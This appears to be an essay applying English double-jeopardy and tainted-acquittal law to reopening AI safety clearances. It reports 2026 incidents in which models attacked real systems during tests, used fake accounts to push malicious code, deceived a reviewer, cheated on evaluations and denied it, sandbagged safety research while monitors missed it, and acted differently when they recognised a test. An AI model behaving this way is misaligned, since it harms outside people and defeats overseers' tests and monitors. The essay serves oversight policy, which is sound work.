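Comparing a model with its competitors can help an assessor decide what the evidence proves and whether a restriction would do any good, as the June dispute over Fable 5 showed. The comparison can change quickly as other models catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Evidence that a model helps hackers may therefore no longer justify restricting it once the model is a year old.

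When several companies' models share a fault, each company could excuse its own model by pointing to the others. To prevent this, the assessor should ask what attackers could still use if all of those companies fixed their models, which would mostly be open-weight models and older tools. A shared fault is then a reason to reopen the clearance of every model that has it.

The comparison also matters much less when the model itself causes the harm. A criminal needs only one helpful model, so a second adds little. But if two models break into strangers' computers without being asked, the second does further damage, and neither model's conduct excuses the other's. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its testing.

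### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the site Hugging Face. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

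All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompts also left out which systems were off limits.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

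Anthropic first gave a fairly comforting explanation of the incidents, describing them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test). On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed everything was part of the exercise.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also admitted it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

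Researchers reached the new interpretation by experimenting on the old transcripts. They restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The original model's belief that it was in a simulation looks like an excuse it reasoned its way into, although nobody can be sure what it believed.

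All of this evidence is new if "new" means that nobody considered it at clearance, but it might not be new under the New South Wales rule. The earliest transcript had been in Anthropic's files since January, and the company runs exercises like these before releasing a model. If a run took place before the model's release, Anthropic could have found the incident by reading its own logs. The rule would then protect the clearance because Anthropic could have found the incident but missed it, which is a very poor reason to leave a clearance in place.

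The evidence is also reliable. Anthropic has the full logs, published the Mythos 5 transcript, and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate. It also built a simulated exercise with no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Frequency is harder to judge. Six runs out of 141,006 is only about one in 23,500, but few of those runs can have combined an impossible task with an accidental route to the internet, and the simulated version suggests that Mythos 5 usually behaves badly when the two coincide. The assessor has to estimate how often users will create that situation. Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also concedes that its testing before release "did not warn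 us" of misalignment this severe.

The evidence counts more against Mythos 5's clearance than Fable 5's. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped all three of the main incidents, so the evidence gives little reason to doubt that clearance. Mythos 5's partners use it for security work with fewer safeguards, in conditions much closer to those of the tests. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

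This evidence is strong enough to reopen Mythos 5's clearance. The review would probably lead to a rule that Mythos 5 may work unattended only with a system that blocks harmful actions as they happen, or to a move to Mythos 5.1. The evidence would not justify shutting down Fable 5.

The date of the reopening also matters, because the July report already contained the most worrying facts. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that its target was real and had kept going. An assessor who accepted Anthropic's first explanation would have blamed the contractor's setup and closed the case. Showing that this explanation was wrong took six weeks and a set of experiments. AISI had also caught Mythos 5 attacking real targets in its own July tests. A developer's innocent explanation should therefore not prevent a reopening until someone has tested it. The Court of Appeal treated Dobson's contamination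 argument in much the same way.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

On 28 September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model had tried to plant malicious code in open-source projects during simulated security exercises. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gave the rate in its headline. OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier, so the findings looked like damaging new evidence about a deployed model.

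Most of the evidence was old. AISI states that it ran the tests before Astra's public release, and OpenAI described the behaviour in the system card it published on release day. OpenAI cleared the model despite knowing that Astra might do this. By 4 September, Gooding had already reported the behaviour in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

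The system card gives a lower rate than the later headline. Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when its instructions did not mention the internet. It created fake identities and made useful contributions to win developers' trust before submitting the malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

The 29.2% figure could count as new evidence only if OpenAI did not have it when the model was cleared. Even then, it would matter only if the clearance depended on the rate being as low as 12%, and there is little sign that it did. OpenAI may well have been wrong to release a model that did this in 12% of runs, but that is an objection to the original decision.

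AISI's finding that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 is more likely to count as new. OpenAI's summary of the AISI tests in the system card gives no rates for older models, although OpenAI may have known them. The comparison is central to the clearance because OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors', but said it was still confident in releasing the model because its tests showed that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol.

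In one of those tests, OpenAI planted a shortcut in the software around very difficult hacking exercises. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. So Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's. Both results may be correct, since a model can learn not to attack the software around an exercise and still attack other people's software. But OpenAI's general claim that Astra is better at staying within its limits now needs a qualification.

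AISI's evidence has limits too. Other AI models simulated every response that Astra received, and Astra often considered whether the setting was fake. AISI had not yet worked out how much this affected its actions. The tests also ran with Astra's cyber classifiers off, but the public uses the model with them on. The evidence is enough to reopen one part of the clearance, though it falls well short of a reason to withdraw the model. Reopening that part would mean testing Astra and Sol side by side on a wider range of temptations, with safeguards both on and off.

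A finding from November is much more clearly new. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI discovered Astra had been underperforming on AI safety research tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. Before release, AISI had found no sabotage of safety research. OpenAI had reported that Astra could underperform without detection when told to, so at clearance it had considered the ability but not the behaviour.

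This finding weakens two of the reasons for releasing Astra: its better alignment and the monitoring meant to catch lapses. It may also cast doubt on some of the ability scores. If Astra also held back on hacking tests, that would change little, because OpenAI already gives it the highest rating for hacking. But OpenAI rated it below High for the ability to improve AI, and a model that quietly does poor research could get that rating even if its real ability is higher, so OpenAI should recheck that rating first.

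## When the first clearance came from a tainted process

If GPT-6 Astra also held back during its pre-release tests, OpenAI cleared it on scores that understate what it can do. The clearance would be doubtful even without new evidence of danger, because the fault would lie in how OpenAI reached it. English law handles this kind of fault separately from new evidence, through a procedure for "tainted" acquittals that is seven years older than Part 10.

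### Quashing an acquittal because of interference

Sections 54 to 57 of the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* apply when somebody has interfered with or intimidated a juror, witness or potential witness in a case that ended in an acquittal. A court must first convict someone of perverting the course of justice, intimidating a witness or juror, or helping or encouraging another person to commit perjury. The offender could be the defendant's cousin, acting without the defendant's knowledge.

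The court that convicts the cousin then decides whether there is a "real possibility" that the jury would not have acquitted but for the interference. If there is, and a new prosecution would not be contrary to the interests of justice, the court issues a certificate. The prosecutor can then ask the High Court to quash the acquittal. The High Court must do so if four conditions hold, and must refuse otherwise:

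- the jury would likely not have acquitted but for the interference
- a new prosecution would not be contrary to the interests of justice, because of the passage of time or for any other reason
- the acquitted person has had a reasonable opportunity to make written representations
- the conviction for interference will stand, so the court has to wait if an appeal is pending

Both courts apply a "but for" test, but the High Court's is stricter. Suppose the cousin frightened off one of three eyewitnesses, and the jury disbelieved the other two. A third witness might have changed the verdict, so the first court should issue the certificate. The High Court could still think that the jury would probably have disbelieved all three, in which case the acquittal would stand even though the cousin's crime had been proven.

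None of this requires new evidence about the original offence. At the retrial, the prosecutor can present the case the first jury should have heard.

| | Part 10 | The 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the prosecutor needs | New and compelling evidence of guilt | A conviction for interference that likely caused the acquittal |
| Offences covered | The serious offences on a list | Any offence |
| Gatekeeper | The Director of Public Prosecutions | The court that convicted the person who interfered |
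| Court that can quash the acquittal | Court of Appeal | High Court |
| Limit on applications | One | None stated |
| Older cases | Covered | Only offences allegedly committed since 15 April 1997 |

In 2001 the Law Commission considered whether the safeguards it wanted for cases reopened on new evidence should also apply to tainted acquittals, and mostly decided they should not. It rejected a time limit, and it saw no sense in a minimum level of seriousness, because people interfere with minor trials too and should not benefit from doing so. It thought a prosecutor should be able to ask for a third trial if the second was also tainted, since the purpose is "to secure one fair trial". But a prosecutor who alleged taint and failed to prove it should, in its view, get no further application on any ground.

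It is unclear whether prosecutors have ever used the procedure, and no successful application seems to be on the public record. One likely reason is that so much has to happen before anyone can apply.

### What the Law Commission wanted to change

Oddly, the procedure does not cover a bribed or threatened judge. The Law Commission wanted to add judges, magistrates and magistrates' clerks, along with offences of bribery and conspiracy. It considered adding police officers or prosecutors who deliberately sabotage their own case, but thought this went too far. Apart from witnesses, it wanted to cover only people directly involved in the court's decision. That limit would not suit AI, because a developer usually both prepares the evidence and makes the decision.

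The requirement for a conviction caused the most argument. If the person who threatened a witness has died or fled abroad, nobody can convict them and the acquittal stands. Police chiefs wanted the court to decide for itself whether the interference had taken place. The Commission pointed out that the acquitted person would be the prosecutor's only opponent at the hearing and might know nothing about the interference, while the alleged culprit would be absent and have little reason to answer. It recommended doing without a conviction only if the culprit was dead, abroad, unidentified or out of reach, and the interference was proved to the criminal standard.

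The Commission also thought the word "likely" was too vague and preferred "more likely than not". Some of the people it consulted wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the Commission replied that a court could hardly ever be that sure about a trial that never took place. It wanted an open hearing with lawyers and cross-examination instead of written representations alone. By late 2024, Parliament had made none of these changes to sections 54 and 55.

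### Developers that hide or select results

A safety assessment can be tainted in a similar way if a developer conceals results or publishes only the flattering ones. Volkswagen and Boeing each won approval for a product after keeping an important fact from a regulator. None of the 2026 AI episodes described here establishes comparable concealment, although some show how it could happen.

Anthropic's first search for incidents in its security tests relied on an AI agent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic published its mistake, so this looks like an honest omission. But the company apparently noticed the gap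 only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

The wider search that followed had its own risk of taint, because a Claude model helped decide which records of Claude's misconduct people would read. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having people or another company's model recheck a random sample.

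OpenAI's dispute with three safety researchers it dismissed also raises a risk. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company announced the dismissals on 9 October 2026, saying the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

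The researchers' accusation is broad and does not identify a particular test result that OpenAI hid or changed, so it does not show that any clearance was tainted. Still, outside evaluators depend on staff to tell them what a company's documents leave out. If employees now think that speaking frankly with METR could get them fired, METR will have less of the information it needs for later assessments, and nobody will be able to identify what is missing.

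### Evaluators without independence or access

English courts treat some acquittals as void without requiring an application under the 1996 Act. According to the Law Commission, one example is an acquittal by magistrates who never gave the prosecution a chance to present its evidence. A clearance that relies on an outside evaluation is equally invalid if the evaluator never had a proper chance to test the model.

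The Commission also considered sham trials abroad, imagining a businessman who steals £50 million from English pensioners and then arranges for a friendly government to try him and acquit him. It recommended that English courts be able to disregard a foreign acquittal if that is in the interests of justice. They would consider whether the foreign court was independent and impartial and whether the trial was meant to shield the defendant. This test would suit AI better than the 1996 Act because it doesn't require anyone to be convicted first.

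In September 2026 there was a possible case of missing access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of Mythos 5.1's pre-release testing, the first time it had done so with any of its models. The timing looked bad because AISI had published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 five weeks earlier.

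The late access also has an innocent explanation. After the July incident described in that report, AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most testing could resume that week, so it could not have run those evaluations on Mythos 5.1 in early September anyway. Neither side seems to have given this as the reason. AISI did eventually get access, and by late October it had published results from 300 simulated exercises with the model. Mythos 5.1's clearance would be tainted only if Anthropic had claimed that it was supported by a test AISI never ran.

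The episode does show that an evaluator with no right to test is in a weak position. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. An evaluator that needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful, even if its staff never act on it.

The American testing centre, CAISI, has a different problem, because it belongs to the department that issued the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That puts it in an awkward position when it tests a successor to either model. This is again only a risk, and to show taint, a critic would need evidence that someone changed a test or a conclusion to suit the department.

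METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents is an example of better access. Anthropic agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. But the agreement runs for only eight weeks at first, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it, so a company that disliked the direction of an investigation could let it lapse.

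### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a clean result misleading even if the developer is honest and the evaluator has everything it asked for. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a news report from early December, OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The summary gives no rates. It establishes a risk for any clearance based on how these models behaved in tests, but it doesn't show that a particular clearance was wrong.

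Anthropic has published figures on how often treating a situation as a test affects its models' choices. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

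This is the closest thing to demonstrated taint in the 2026 evidence, because it links recognition to what the model did. But cheema complains, with good reason, that the safety report gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect. The model might have refused a dangerous request it would otherwise have granted, or it might only have worded an answer more carefully. Anthropic has measured how often the effect occurred. In English law, this would be like knowing how often something influenced a witness but not whether it changed the testimony.

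Some models interfere with a test more directly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in an AISI study had cheated on hacking exercises, and that most would not admit it. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the testing software for leaked answers.

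A human who did that in an exam would certainly be interfering with it. But an assessor would rarely clear a model because of an inflated hacking score, so the cheating would fail the "but for" test. AISI also had people check the runs behind its published scores. The study shows that models interfered, but it shows no tainted result.

### The October analyses of Mythos 5

On 23 October 2026 Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of what Mythos 5 did in AISI's July tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, and AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet, with the usual cyber safeguards off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the tests covered seven models and 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the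 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no real harm.

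Both organisations then recreated the incident with simulated responses, so that no model could reach the real internet. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of attempts in Anthropic's recreations. Three newer models, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model, did so in 0% to 13% of attempts. Researchers could cut Mythos 5's rate to 13% by inserting observations about harm to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once it had started the attack, however, it stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, and in 5% when it received more information that the developers were real.

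AISI changed what Mythos 5 knew by editing a summary of its work. During a long task, software periodically asks a model to write such a summary, and the model continues from it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

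They also built 100 new simulated exercises to see whether the July behaviour was a one-off. Eight models tried them, most three to five times each. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
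| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic and AISI agree that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, and later Anthropic models did this much more often.

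If Mythos 5.1 were no better than Mythos 5 except that it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would attack in 60% of the runs where it didn't recognise one. To bring the overall rate down to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 1 − 0.3 ÷ 60, or 99.5%, of runs. In Anthropic's own audit, recognising a test affected a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts, and that rate would cut attacks only from 60% to 39%. The comparison is loose, because the audit used different tests and a model may recognise a test without leaving any trace of it, but it suggests that better training accounts for at least some of the drop in attacks.

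That would not settle whether the newer models are safe to leave unattended. Anthropic measured how often a model starts an attack, whereas AISI used edited summaries to place a model in the middle of one. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 then frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. Only Opus 5.5 never did, and AISI thinks its better behaviour may come partly from suspecting that it was being tested.

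GPT-5.5's score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because the main reasons for holding back in the model's reasoning were practical obstacles, such as trouble getting an account. For the newer Anthropic models, the reasons were mostly harm or the limits of the task.

For Mythos 5, these results are new evidence of bad behaviour and have little to do with taint. For the newer models, they show only a risk of taint, but the risk is serious because their clean results are the kind an assessor would want to rely on.

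GPT-6 Astra has almost the opposite problem. In 89% of AISI's runs, it correctly labelled the responses it was getting as fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as unreal may attack more freely than it would in use, so the test could overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model labels its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 labelled a real maintainer as fake for poor reasons, citing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and sometimes even the 2026 date.

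When a model recognises a test, a clean result should lose more weight than a bad one, because the model may have behaved well only for the test. But a model that attacks because it believes that nobody is real may make the same mistake in actual use. OpenAI has reported such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

### Whether recognition counts as interference

A defendant who wears a suit and speaks politely in court is not interfering with the trial, even if they are rude everywhere else. A model that answers more carefully because it suspects a test does not seem much different. Even lying does not always count as interference under English law. A witness who commits perjury without anyone's encouragement does not trigger the 1996 Act, and nearly everyone the Law Commission consulted wanted to keep that rule.

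A jury decides what happened on an earlier occasion, and how the defendant behaves in court is little evidence of that. An assessor, however, uses a model's conduct in the test as a sample of its conduct in use. If the model behaves differently in the two settings, the sample is unrepresentative, whatever the reason for the difference. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to beat the emissions test, whereas a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. But the cars' emissions would have been just as harmful if the software had come about by accident.

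So recognition is not interference in the English sense, but it can still taint an assessment. The 1996 Act already partly disregards fault, since a person can lose an acquittal because of something a stranger did. An assessor should go further and order a new test even if nobody did anything wrong.

A critic who wants to reopen a clearance should still have to meet the "but for" test, by showing a real possibility that the model would have failed if it had not recognised the safety test. Otherwise, developers could fairly object that every clearance is open to attack. If most new models recognise at least some tests, a critic could call any clean result tainted.

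A court can only guess how an untainted trial would have ended, but researchers can run an untainted, or at least less tainted, test. They can remove the details that revealed it was a test, start from records of real work, or suppress the internal signs that the model recognizes the test, and then compare the failure rates. If the rates barely differ, the recognition did not matter and the clearance should stand.

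Fault still matters as evidence about the model. Suppose that 1% of models like this one are unacceptable, and that developers of unacceptable models are ten times as likely to hide a result as developers of acceptable ones. Discovering a hidden result then raises the probability that the model is unacceptable from 1% to about 9%, because the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99. An assessor learns much less from discovering that the model recognised a test, because a safe model can do that just as easily as a dangerous one.

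### The worked example with a tainted first test

In the invented example of a model whose failure rate is either 0.1% or an unacceptable 5%, a clean clearance test and three later failures together gave a 6% chance that the rate was 5%. Suppose it turns out that the model recognised every run of the clearance test and would have behaved perfectly whatever its real failure rate. The clean result then deserves no weight. Starting from the same odds of 1 to 99, the three later failures alone put the chance of a 5% rate at about 91%.

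More often, the model will recognise only some of the runs. If it recognised half of them and could fail only in the other half, an unacceptable model's failure rate in the clearance test would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and its chance of 100 clean runs would rise from 0.6% to about 8% (0.975^100). An acceptable model's chance would rise only slightly, to 95%, so the clean result would favour the acceptable rate by about 12 to 1 instead of 153 to 1.

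| Share of the clearance test that the model recognised | How strongly the clean result favours the acceptable rate | Chance that the rate is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 153 to 1 | 6% |
| Half | 12 to 1 | 45% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6 to 1 | 85% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 91% |

If a model recognised only half of its clearance test, the clean result has already lost more than nine-tenths of its weight as evidence. An assessor who learns this should therefore not keep half of the original confidence.

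These figures assume the model did not recognise the later test. If it did, and failed three times anyway, its failure rate in ordinary use may be higher still.

### What the assessor should require

The two thresholds of the English "but for" test can be adapted to models. A real possibility that the taint changed the result should be enough to require retesting the affected finding. Voiding the whole clearance should require an assessor to find that an untainted process would more likely than not have led to a refusal.

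An outsider who alleges taint should have to show that something distorted the assessment, for example by pointing to a missing test run or a clear gap between the model's conduct in realistic and artificial settings. The developer should then have to show that the model would have been cleared without the distortion. English law puts the whole burden on the prosecutor, but an acquitted person cannot rerun the trial, whereas a developer has the model and the transcripts and can usually repeat the disputed test within days.

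Voiding a clearance also does more damage than quashing an acquittal. A person whose acquittal is quashed is still presumed innocent, but a model whose clearance is voided may no longer be used. Hospitals and businesses should not lose a model because it recognised a test that its developer ran in good faith. The clearance should then stand, with the affected finding marked as unproven, unless the model fails the fresh test or other evidence points to danger.

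Deliberate concealment deserves harsher treatment. If a developer hid a result that mattered to the decision, the clearance should be void even if the model might have passed with the result disclosed. The "but for" test should not apply here, because the developer is the one party that could benefit from it, by destroying the records needed to apply it. American drug law treats material untrue statements in an application similarly.

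The fresh test must differ from the old one, because a model that recognised the first exercise as a test can recognise it again. A more realistic exercise may work for a while, but if models keep getting better at spotting tests, it may become impossible to give them a fair one. The clearance would then have to rest on things that do not depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested, such as records of its conduct in real work and controls that block harmful actions.

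## Who should decide, and what happens to the model meanwhile

Retesting a model may take days and arguing about the result may take months, and someone has to decide whether people can use the model meanwhile. Under English law, the Director of Public Prosecutions decides whether a case is worth bringing, the Court of Appeal decides whether to quash the acquittal, and a Crown Court judge decides whether a charged person waits in custody or on bail. Existing and proposed AI laws mostly give all the equivalent decisions to one body.

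### A gatekeeper for complaints

English law filters applications by requiring the Director's consent and by allowing only prosecutors to apply. Under Part 10, a "prosecutor" means a body responsible for public prosecutions, according to the explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, so a bereaved family cannot apply to the Court of Appeal on its own. Applications to reopen an AI model's clearance need filtering even more, because anyone with an account can search for jailbreaks, and companies have a motive to report their competitors' models.

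Regulators also have few people to check such reports. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each check took as long as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, the whole unit, doing nothing else, could finish about 108 a year.

The nearest thing to a gatekeeper today is the EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 90*, it needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. This standard is much lower than the Director's, but it is appropriate for an alert that can lead only to an investigation.

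However, the AI Office can investigate without an alert and can ignore one, so the panel can prompt an investigation but can't decide whether one happens. The panel may also be slow to act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A third of the members must agree before the panel can ask for a developer's documents, and the AI Office may refuse the request.

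A small group of on-duty panel members would be a better gatekeeper. They would decide within two days whether a report deserves urgent testing, and write down why. Anyone applying for a lasting restriction on a model should need the group's consent first. Nobody should need that consent to run a test, just as English detectives can re-examine a stored jacket without permission. A developer should not need it to reopen its own clearance either.

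### What the European Commission can do

Mätzler lists several channels through which the AI Office learns of possible problems, including a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. If a developer's answers are not enough, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office itself evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

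The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the detailed rules. Officials can demand the model's weights and every level of access the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer stop logging their tests, so it cannot see the questions and train its next model on them. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. That is sensible, although many of the most experienced evaluators work for developers.

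*Article 93* of the EU AI Act contains the strongest powers. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also tries to take copies out of use. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

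Oddly, the wording sets a clearer standard for the milder measure. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". Judges would probably still want stronger reasons for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

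The EU rules also contain something close to double jeopardy. If a developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can also formally close a case that might have led to a fine. The Implementing Regulation then lists grounds for reopening the case:

- the measures the Commission requested are ineffective
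- the developer has broken its commitments
- the decision to close the case relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly

The ground for reopening a case over misleading information serves the same purpose as the English rule on tainted acquittals, but does not require anyone to have been convicted. However, the listed grounds are only examples, and the Commission can reopen a case any number of times. The closed case also concerns whether the developer can be fined, so closing it does not clear the model.

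The Commission has so far asked questions and issued warnings. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Uuk reports that by late November the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of early December, no qualified alert, model evaluation or withdrawal request seems to be public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a developer's tests.

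The slow start is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice". The bigger flaw in the design is that the Commission investigates, decides and imposes the fine. A developer can challenge its decisions in the EU courts, but only after the Commission has made them.

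### The White House accord and the AI Kill Switch Act

American officials have shown that they can shut down a model, but no law sets out when they should. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the country has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework or standard for using it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not fill this gap. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the six companies hiring outside auditors had also agreed to set up internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. No reported term of the accord lets an auditor suspend a model or take evidence to a court. An auditor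 may well find a problem early, but the company that pays the auditor will decide how to respond. The EU would also count the audit contract against the auditor if the auditor later applied to evaluate models for the Commission.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first, but would rule alone on the developer's objection. A federal appeals court would be the first independent body to review the case. The bill sets no expiry date for shutdown orders.

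Some of the bill's details are worth copying. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an order must be proportionate to the incident. The developer must preserve the model's weights and records, which a later hearing will need as evidence, and must tell users how the order affects them. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when their use is justified. This bill is fairly clear about the first two, but its weakness is the third, because the Secretary cannot issue an order until an incident has occurred.

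| | Who can start a review | Who decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
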